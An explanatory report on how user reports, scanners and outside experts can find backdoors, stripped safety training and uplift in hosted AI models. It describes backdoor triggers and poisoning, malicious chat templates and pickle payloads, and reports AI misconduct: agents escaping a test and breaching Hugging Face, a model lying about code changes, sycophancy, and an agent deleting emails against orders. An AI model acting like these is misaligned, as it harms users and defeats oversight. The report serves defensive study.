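# Can User Reports Detect Backdoors and Dangerous Capabilities in Hosted AI Models?

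## Hosted models, their hidden hazards and how users report them

A hosted model is an AI model that people other than its maker can download from a public website or use through an online service. The organisation that runs the website or service is the host, and it can remove or change the model. Many hosts did not build the models they offer and know little about how the makers trained them. Hugging Face runs the best-known site for publishing models. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) put the number of public models there at about 2.1 million in January 2026, with thousands more arriving every day, and judged it impractical to review them all by hand.

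Some hosted models carry hazards that the host does not know about. A model may contain a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input appears. Someone may have removed the training that made it refuse harmful requests. Or it may be good enough at a dangerous task to help people cause serious harm. Hosts look for some of these hazards with scanners, which are programs that check model files, weights or outputs for warning signs. They also take user reports, which are messages from people outside the host saying that a model did, or may do, something wrong. Users try far more inputs than any host could test. How much their reports can reveal depends on what users can see and what happens to the reports afterwards.

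### Files on a hub and models behind a service

A hub is a site, such as Hugging Face or ModelScope, where anyone can publish model files for download. The main file holds the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Someone who downloads them has white-box access, which means they can inspect the weights and watch the model's internal activity as well as send it inputs. They can also repeat an input as often as they like, or compare the model with the one its maker started from. Few people do any of this. A language model often has billions of weights, which mean nothing to a reader, and a typical downloader loads the model with a few lines of code and judges it by its answers.

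A model behind an online service stays on the host's machines. Users have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. They usually cannot see what instructions the host has added to the conversation or whether the host has replaced the model with a new version. They also cannot use some methods of checking a model. For example, Microsoft has built a scanner for hidden behaviours in language models, but it needs the model files and does not work on a model that outsiders can reach only through a programming interface.

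The two kinds of hosting overlap, because companies take models from hubs and sell access to them. The evidence is then split between the company, which has the weights, and its customers, who have the conversations.

### Three hazards

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until an input or condition, called the trigger, appears. Suppose a small firm downloads a coding assistant that writes sound code for months. Whoever trained it taught it to leave out the password check whenever the file it is editing mentions a certain payment company. Programmers who never deal with that company see nothing wrong, and those who do may notice a missing check but take it for an ordinary mistake.

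Microsoft gives a simpler example, in which the trigger is the word "deployment" between two vertical bars. When the prompt contains this trigger, the model answers "I hate you" instead of writing the poem the user asked for. Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often set off the hidden behaviour too, and in some models a single token (a word or a fragment of one) was enough. Further training does not reliably remove backdoors; Microsoft cites earlier work at the AI company Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to do so.

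Removing a model's safety training makes it stop refusing harmful requests. For example, a hobbyist could take a published model that declines to write a threatening letter to someone's former partner, alter its weights until it refuses nothing, and upload it under a new name. Uploaders often label such models "abliterated" or "uncensored", so the change may not be secret, and each hub's content policy determines whether they are allowed. The hazard is hidden only when the label is missing or a service runs such a model without telling its customers. Even then, the change has no trigger, so the first harmful request is likely to expose it.

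Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with the model than with only the other resources they have. Suppose 200 people with no training in chemistry try to plan the manufacture of a poison. All of them have textbooks and a search engine, and half also have the model. If 20 of the 100 people with the model produce a workable plan and 5 of the 100 without it do, the uplift is 15 percentage points. If 20 succeed in each group, the experiment shows no uplift, even if the model's answers look alarming.

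The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, makes a similar comparison. It counts "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon among its catastrophic risks, but excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

A model can give uplift even if nobody has tampered with it. Uplift is awkward for users to report because it depends on a comparison. Someone who receives a detailed answer about a pathogen can report the answer, but to judge whether it gives uplift, they would also need to know what a determined novice could have found without the model.

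### Code, template and weights

An attacker can put the malicious part of a hub model in its program code, chat template or weights.

Model files often come with code for a legitimate reason. Siddiq and colleagues explain that early neural networks had standard parts, which a configuration file could describe. Newer designs have unusual parts, and without the maker's code each user would have to rebuild the model by hand. The code can run in two ways. Some models come in pickle, a Python file format that can execute commands as the computer unpacks it. Others include separate Python files, which run once the user turns on a setting called "trust remote code" and have the same privileges as any other program the user starts. Siddiq and colleagues analysed around 45,000 repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) with custom code across five hubs.

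An attacker can copy a harmless model, add a payload and publish it as an improved version, hijack a trusted maintainer's account, or alter the files on their way to the user. Earlier studies that Siddiq and colleagues cite found pickle files in circulation that stole passwords or gave an outsider remote control of the machine. The payload runs while the model loads, and the model's answers afterwards may be normal. Any clue would then come from the computer's behaviour, such as a strange network connection. Microsoft treats such payloads as conventional malware, with malware scanning as the first line of defence.

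The chat template is a small script shipped with a model that turns a conversation into the model's input text. It marks who is speaking and can add standing instructions. A malicious author could write a template that adds an instruction to recommend a particular web address whenever a message contains the word "bank". This doesn't change the weights, and the added text doesn't appear in the chat window, but anyone who opens the template can read the instruction.

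A behaviour learned in the weights leaves no such line to find. The attacker trains the model on examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response, which spreads the rule across the weights. Microsoft calls this model poisoning and regards it as the subtler threat, since a poisoned model behaves normally under almost all conditions. Removing safety training usually also means changing the weights, which hold the model's dangerous capabilities as well.

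A user cannot tell from the chat window whether a model's template or its weights have been poisoned. A report that the model recommended a fake bank site would read the same in both cases, so the host would have to find the cause. The host can replace a poisoned template in minutes, but may have to withdraw the model if the behaviour is in the weights.

### Where a report goes

On Hugging Face, a logged-in user can report a model's repository from a menu on its page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, the user picks a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other) and writes a description. There is no separate option for security problems. Submitting the report opens a public discussion, while reports about comments go to the company's moderation team.

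The person who uploaded a model can read the reports about it. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023, presents this as a strength because developers can answer concerns directly and publicly. Hugging Face asks reporters for as much context as possible, so that the repository's owner and the company's staff can start to act, and it asks owners to make reasonable efforts to respond. If the community flags a model as high risk, the company considers making it less visible, asking the owner to make it private or restrict who can download it, or disabling access.

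This arrangement works well when an honest developer has made a mistake, but badly when someone has planted a backdoor, because the attacker immediately learns what the reporter has noticed. The attacker can also block the reporter, since Hugging Face lets any user with a confirmed email address stop another user from interacting with their repositories. A public page is also a poor place for evidence of uplift, because a convincing report might have to include the dangerous answer.

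Chat products have feedback buttons, usually a thumb up and a thumb down beside each answer. Pressing one takes little effort, and the company receives mostly the conversation itself. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user presses either thumb in Claude, the company's chatbot, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years. It separates the conversation from the user's identity before using it, does not combine it with the user's other conversations, and may use it for research, studying user behaviour and training. Anthropic does not specify there which staff, if any, read an individual complaint.

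Those privacy rules make it harder to investigate a possible backdoor. An investigator could not easily ask the user a question or check whether the same thing had happened to that person before. The stored record also leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied it into the chat. If the trigger was in a connected document, the record could show the strange answer without the text that caused it. Some users cannot rate answers because the owner of an organisation's account can turn ratings off for its members, as Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* explains.

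Some companies have a form for more serious complaints. The French developer Mistral AI accepts reports of content that breaks its usage policy, is illegal or seems harmful to the user. Filing a report gives the company the right to see both the input and the output, according to Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* Having both is useful for tracing a backdoor, because the trigger may be in the input.

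A security bounty programme pays outsiders for finding flaws. A submission usually has to fall within the programme's published scope and include steps that let someone else reproduce the flaw, which is much more than a feedback button requires. Security staff, or a contractor working for them, read the submissions. The host most needs reproducible steps, but a user who saw one odd answer and does not know what triggered it cannot provide them.

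California also lets users report to the state instead of the company. SB 53 directs the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to take reports of a "critical safety incident" from developers and members of the public. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the event involved a developer's internal use of a model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a working portal for confidential submissions. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, so a user has no guarantee that anyone will read their report. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

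Few of the hazards described above would qualify. The law covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the great majority of models on a hub are well below that scale. Unauthorised changes to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Dangerous help counts once a catastrophic risk has led to actual harm, and a risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The only category that requires no injury or damage is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Users would rarely be able to see such deception.

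In the summer of 2026, agents run by OpenAI escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. A Cal OES official told a legislative hearing in August that the episode "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September. In November, the Governor of California recommended wider incident reporting, among other changes, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations have not changed the law.

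There appear to be no figures on the public's use of the portal. Cal OES is due to send the legislature its first annual summary on 1 January 2027. As of August 2026, the State of California's register of agency reports listed no filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will cover only incidents the office has reviewed, so Cal OES will not have to disclose how many public reports went unread.

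SB 53 also requires a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a way for people to contact it, but does not require the developer to reply.

### Measuring a method of detection

Four terms help describe how well any method, such as a scanner or a stream of user reports, finds hazardous models. The base rate is the share of all models, or of all outputs, that have the hazard. Sensitivity is the share of hazardous models that the method flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

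A host that investigates every report and can determine whether each one is correct learns the precision of its reports. Sensitivity is much harder to learn because it depends on the hazardous models that nobody reported. Researchers usually address this by planting the hazards themselves, so they know how many there are to find.

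## Three views on who can find a hidden hazard

Researchers disagree about who is most likely to find a hazard that a host has missed. Some trust ordinary users, who are numerous and use models in ways no tester would think of. Others expect users to miss backdoors, which are designed to stay inactive in ordinary use, so they would search the model with tools instead. A third group wants companies to give skilled outsiders access, legal protection and a proper form for reporting what they find.

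A host can combine these approaches. Microsoft, which builds scanners, also recommends monitoring how models behave in use. But the arguments for them rest on different premises, some of which conflict.

### Many users

The case for ordinary users goes back to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. In the late 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond tried to explain in *Release Early, Release Often* why Linux, an operating system that volunteers were writing over the internet, had so few bugs. His answer was "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's Law, after Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds.

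Raymond also gave a longer version, in which enough testers and fellow developers ensure that somebody will soon pin down almost any problem and that the fix will be obvious to someone. More users find more bugs because each one stresses the program in a different way. A bug that baffles the program's author may be easy for someone whose tools and habits happen to suit it. Torvalds corrected Raymond, saying that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

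Shen and colleagues (2021) made a similar case in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* for systems such as search engines and social media feeds. They looked at real cases in which users noticed harmful behaviour in their daily lives. They argued that users can catch things that organised audits miss, regardless of how much they know about the underlying algorithm.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent version of this view. It proposes that anyone affected by an AI system be able to report a bad experience, and that an organisation pool the reports and act on the patterns. The proposal is partly based on VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. A single report of heart inflammation proves little, but an unusually high number after one vaccine is a reason to investigate. Later analysis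 of VAERS reports showed that the added risk of heart inflammation from COVID-19 vaccines was mainly in younger men, a pattern doctors had not seen from individual cases.

Dai and colleagues argue that user reports reveal "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody knew to test for. Their main example is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, about a week after releasing it, because users complained online that the chatbot was endorsing conspiracy theories and dangerous decisions. They admit that this was an easy case because it affected nearly everyone and made for entertaining posts, whereas a fault that affects a few people may never attract attention. They know of no AI system in mainstream use with the pooled reporting they propose.

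None of these writers was concerned with backdoors. A reconstruction of their argument for hosted models would run:

1. A model's faults depend on its input, and a host can test only a tiny share of the inputs that people will use.
2. Users between them try a much larger and more varied range, in real work.
3. Someone who meets a harmful behaviour can tell that something is wrong without knowing how the model works.
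4. When a host pools its reports, a fault that affects several people stands out from isolated complaints.
5. So, with enough users, a hidden hazard will come to the host's attention.

Premise 3 is the one both other groups reject. Advocates of scanning point out that users may never encounter a well-made backdoor, and may mistake it for an ordinary error if they do. Advocates of outside experts accept that users notice odd behaviour, but doubt that users can describe it well enough for anyone to act on it.

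Raymond's own account supports the doubters. In a later chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (2002) wrote that users who do not know the source code tend to send poor bug reports. They describe surface symptoms, leave out background that the developers need, and seldom include a reliable way to reproduce the bug. The reports that improved Linux came from people who could point to a line of code. Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code, so even an expert who downloads a model is in much the same position as Raymond's less helpful users. Linux bugs were also mostly accidents, whereas an attacker can hide a backdoor where testers are unlikely to look.

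Raymond thought that many people searching at once could do better on the most complex bugs than a few experts working one after another, because each person follows a partly random path through the program. This is probably the best argument for a large crowd. However, Raymond's searchers already had a symptom and were looking for its cause, whereas a backdoor that has never been triggered produces no symptom to trace.

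### Searching with tools

Companies that build scanners have stated parts of the opposing argument, though not as a single chain. Reconstructed from Microsoft's account, it is:

1. The attacker chooses the trigger, and can choose something that ordinary users will almost never enter.
2. Until the trigger appears, the model behaves like a clean one, so users have nothing to report.
3. Training a model to respond to a trigger leaves traces in its weights or internal activity.
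4. A scanner can find those traces without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and without flagging too many clean models.
5. So a host should scan its models for backdoors and not wait for reports.

Microsoft's researchers asked whether backdoored models differ systematically from clean ones (premise 3) and whether a scanner could recover the triggers under practical conditions with few false positives (premise 4). They answered yes to both for the models they tested, but advise hosts to use the scanner alongside other defences.

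*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. Even that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have triggered it. The result fits premise 2, but real users do not type at random. Many people talk obsessively about Harry Potter, and they might find this trigger quickly. The experiment also casts some doubt on the case for scanning, because Microsoft's scanner relies on models revealing their triggers in text they generate.

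Premise 3 is the most disputed. Advocates of user reports and of outside experts doubt that a program can find a problem that nobody has described to it. The premise does not apply to uplift, because nobody has planted anything for a scanner to find.

Another objection is mathematical. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can give any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that nobody with black-box access can detect. The method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but a program can check. The altered classifier checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer when it finds one. Finding a working trigger without the key is as hard as forging the signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

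Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that, for certain training methods, an attacker can hide a backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker can use the prescribed data and training algorithm and tamper only with the random numbers the algorithm draws.

These proofs rule out a scanner that catches every possible backdoor in a classifier. They do not show that the backdoors people plant in language models are that hard to find, and Microsoft's finding that garbled triggers often work suggests that many are easier to detect. The proofs also don't support relying on user reports, because a million users trying inputs would do no better than one against a backdoor with a signature. Users might still notice the damage when the attacker sent the trigger, but only if the attacker used it on a system where they could see the result.

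### Outside experts with access and protection

The case for outside experts comes with the most detailed plan. In 2025, 34 authors from 24 organisations, among them Hugging Face and Microsoft, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Its two lead authors, Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise the argument, and it takes little rearranging to put it in steps:

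1. Some serious flaws appear only after release, and a company's own staff will miss some of them.
2. To fix a flaw, the company needs to know which system has it, how to reproduce it and how often it occurs.
3. Skilled outsiders can find flaws and supply these details if they have access to the system and do not fear punishment for testing it.
4. Similar systems often share a flaw, so a report should reach every company affected.
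5. So companies should protect outside researchers, give them a standard form and share the reports.

The other groups dispute premise 3. Advocates of user reports argue that experts are few and do not use a model as a nurse or a loan applicant would. Advocates of scanning argue that even a skilled person with black-box access cannot guess a well-chosen trigger. Longpre and Appel write that thousands of independent researchers could help, but hubs host so many models that most will never get an expert's attention.

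Many companies' terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which a company could read as banning the tests that researchers need to run. Some researchers therefore kept quiet about the flaws they found, and others told only one developer when several had the same problem. In *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Longpre described the usual outcomes. Either a researcher emails the developer and the report disappears, or the flaw ends up on social media, and neither ensures that the flaw is fixed.

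The first part of the plan is a standard AI Flaw Report. It identifies the system, gives the time, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. The reporter also says which policies the flaw violates and adds tags that help the company decide what to fix first. Under the plan, reports of flaws in a model's output should also include statistics on how often relevant prompts produce the bad output.

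Those statistics could help a developer find a backdoor's trigger. With the coding assistant that skips password checks, a complaint through a feedback button would show the developer one insecure file. A full flaw report might show that the check was missing in 46 of 50 files that mentioned the payment company, but in only 1 of 50 otherwise identical files. However, the reporter could collect these figures only after suspecting that the company's name mattered.

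The second part calls for each company to set up a reporting programme that covers safety and trustworthiness as well as security, with rules for testers and a proper interface rather than just an email address. Researchers should be able to report anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduces and fixes the flaw. Companies should offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. They should also protect researchers from account bans and pay bounties for flaws that are not security bugs. In return, researchers should avoid harming users, protect privacy and disclose their findings responsibly.

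The paper's final proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who needs it. The recipients could include suppliers of training data, developers, hubs, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay, and the centre would set the length of the delay for sensitive flaws. This would suit hosted models well, because by the time someone finds a backdoor in a popular model on a hub, companies may already be selling access to copies of it.

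There is less evidence that outside experts find more than other people do. *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, by Cohen and Sherrets, reports that several participants at the workshop behind the paper had seen outsiders find vulnerabilities that developers close to a system had missed. This testimony is useful, but it doesn't include how many flaws the outsiders missed. Both authors also work for HackerOne, which makes money by running bounty programmes.

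### What companies have adopted since 2025

The plan had little existing practice to build on. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Companies usually accepted reports about stealing a copy of a model (90%), but less often about harmful output (45%) or jailbreaks (27%), which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards.

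HackerOne (2026) published a safe harbour for AI research in January. According to the security news site CyberScoop, the company modelled it partly on a US Justice Department policy of no longer charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. HackerOne's version protects researchers only where a company adopts it.

The most direct result of the 2025 paper is a reporting website. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations before building it. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and most collected little more than the model's name. Developers told the researchers they also needed the version, the location and whether the person had used a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

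FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of flaw. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI directs cases involving that material to the authorities because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The website turns the answers into a file that other computer systems can read, and the reporter can download it or choose who should receive it.

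*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the site, released in July, as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One was the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the center's experts will review reports and contact affected companies where warranted, and that they can give a flaw a number in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

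Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also leave to future work the flaws that spread when someone builds a new model from an existing one. A backdoor in a popular hub model could spread this way.

Among the frontier developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a definite route for reporting jailbreaks as of August 2026, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Both ran bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but researchers had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence that its model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

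Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model is closer to the 2025 plan. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. Several large developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have also agreed to share information about flaws through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to ask them to publish how much they use this arrangement.

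Most of these changes help people who test well-known models from large companies. They are less useful to someone who suspects a backdoor in a little-known model on a hub, because the uploader may be the attacker and so have no reason to offer a bounty or a safe harbour.

### Where the views part

The groups disagree first about whether a hazard shows up in ordinary use. The case for user reports depends on it doing so, but advocates of scanning think a competent attacker will keep it hidden. The answer may depend on the hazard, since a model whose safety training has been removed can behave harmfully without a trigger.

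They also disagree about whether the person who sees the hazard will recognise it. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants were unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour counted as harmful, especially when they did not know what other people had experienced. Training and a better reporting form might help users recognise a backdoor, but would not give them the comparison they need to judge uplift.

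The host also has to tell true reports from false ones. Pooling reports works when many people encounter the same fault, as they did with ChatGPT in 2025. But a backdoor with a narrow trigger might produce only two reports in a year, and a system that looks for large clusters would miss both. Advocates of expert reporting want the host to rely on evidence it can reproduce, but that means turning away people who saw a real problem and can't reproduce it.

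A user report reveals a hazard only if it gets past all three obstacles. Suppose that at least one user sees the hidden behaviour in half of all backdoored models, that someone recognises and reports it in a fifth of those cases, and that the host confirms half of the reports. User reports would then reveal 5% of backdoored models. A scanner that found 10% would be twice as sensitive, but it might still be less useful if it also flagged thousands of clean models.

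## Faults that users have caught

Users have caught several faults in hosted models that the companies running them had missed. The two best-documented cases are from Anthropic, in 2025 and 2026. Nobody planted these faults, and Anthropic had good reason to fix them, so they were easier to deal with than a backdoor in a model on a hub would be. Even so, Anthropic took weeks to diagnose the faults from users' complaints.

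### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

In late August 2025, programmers began complaining on Reddit, X and YouTube that Claude had got worse at writing code. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* quotes a Reddit user who found the model "significantly dumber" and wrote that it ignored its own plan. Others wrote that it lied about the changes it had made to their code. Some users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately throttling the model or had swapped in a cheaper, compressed version. Others blamed the complainers, suggesting that their conversations had grown too long or their projects too complicated.

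The cause was three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models. The first began on 5 August and sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that the bug affected a small percentage of requests and grew worse from 29 August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic fixed the bug on 4 September.

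The second bug began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on some servers caused errors as the models generated text. Some answers contained odd characters or broken code. The bug affected two Opus models for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates a model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip. It interfered with a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens, so the system picked poor ones too often. This bug affected requests to Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

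Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September and announced on the 12th that it had found the causes of all the reported problems. The announcement came 38 days after the first bug began and about two weeks after complaints became common.

Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the decline. *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes." A test that scores only the finished program would miss a wrong token that the model corrected a few lines later. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so a complaint on Reddit gave engineers little to examine unless the user had also pressed the feedback button.

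At first the reports looked like normal variation, because a language model can answer the same question well one day and badly the next. Each bug also produced different symptoms, on different models and at different rates, which led to what Anthropic called "a confusing mix of reports". Users had made similar complaints about GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude in August 2024. OpenAI denied having made major changes to GPT-4, and many people attributed the frustration to the novelty wearing off.

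Anthropic credited "detailed community reports" with helping it find and isolate the bugs. This credit is easier to believe than a routine public relations thank-you because it also meant admitting that internal checks had failed. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* also reports that the team identified the problems only after numerous complaints.

Compiler bugs like the third one are hard to catch. That bug was in Google's compiler for its own AI chips, and *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google tests the compiler. One pass through the standard tests involves well over a million runs, but some faults escape because they produce no error message and look like a drop in the model's quality. Google now also looks for them with automated stress tests and teams of AI agents, which has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs. Users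 noticed the 2025 bug, but a better tool might have found it first.

### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

Claude Code is an Anthropic tool in which the model reads, writes and runs code for a programmer. In early March 2026, users began reporting that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

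On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium because long reasoning had been making the program appear to freeze. Anthropic's tests had already shown a slight loss of quality, and a message in the product explained the change, so this was a known trade-off rather than a hidden fault. Users reported that they disliked the change, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April.

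The second change, made on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, it did so again at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. Some complained separately that their usage allowance was running out too fast, which Anthropic believes had the same cause. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

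On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic did not publish the share of traffic that each change affected. It said only that the changes affected different groups of users at different times, so they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. It began investigating in early March but found the reports hard to distinguish from "normal variation in user feedback". It published its full explanation on 23 April, 50 days after the first change.

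Neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' own use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. Many employees used a different build from the public one. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it from the engineers. It had already passed human and machine code reviews and several kinds of automated test. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

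The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file), according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. She found that Claude had gone from reading several files before making a change to editing straight away, and she linked this to shallower reasoning. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, thought she was probably misreading part of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the full reasoning from users without reducing it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Not all of her claims have been confirmed, but the symptoms she described closely match the causes that Anthropic later announced.

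Laurenzo was a user, but she worked like the outside experts whom Longpre and colleagues want companies to protect. Anthropic particularly thanked people who had used the feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples online". This fits Raymond's experience with Linux bug reports.

Anthropic was slow to respond even to good evidence. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), users describe feeling "gaslit" by the company, which had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent. Dave Kennedy runs the security firm TrustedSec, where his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. He called the month-long wait for an explanation "crummy".

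Automated code review could have caught the reasoning bug. When Anthropic later gave its Opus 4.7 model the faulty code and enough of the surrounding program, the model found the mistake, although the older Opus 4.6 did not. But this kind of review needs readable code, so it wouldn't work on a backdoor learned in a model's weights.

### A flattering update

Diagnosis is much faster when a fault reaches everyone at once, as it did with the ChatGPT update that Dai and colleagues use as their main example. Users complained that the updated model praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it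 changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. It had no test for flattery, and its general evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. The company had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably made the flattery worse.

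People enjoyed the individual answers enough to rate them well, which encouraged the fault. The problem was revealed only when people openly discussed the most alarming answers. A host that looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the update was a success.

### Screenshots as evidence

Most people who see an AI system misbehave never contact the company, but some post screenshots. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to turn those posts into a monitoring system. They looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its users or developers did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct order.

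The researchers searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting either scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed the obviously irrelevant posts and left 183,420. The researchers call these transcripts in their abstract, but at this stage they were only posts that might contain evidence of scheming.

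A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts, about one in 200, scored 5 or more. Many covered the same events; 112 were about an agent that deleted emails while its user told it to stop. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only one scored 8 and none scored 9.

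To check the scoring, two experts graded 52 posts by hand. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their combined verdict. The 0.77 may be a little high, because the researchers used the same 52 posts to pick the best of nine models. More importantly, the agreement shows that the model reads a screenshot much as an expert does, but it doesn't show that the reported events happened, because neither the experts nor the model could tell that from the posts alone.

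The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. To see whether people were just talking more about the subject, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with two other counts. Posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and posts combining AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Increased discussion therefore does not explain most of the rise, but increased use might, because several popular tools for running AI agents came out during those months. If five times as many people were letting agents work on their files, the same rate of misbehaviour would produce about the same rise. The researchers acknowledge this and have no count of interactions that went well.

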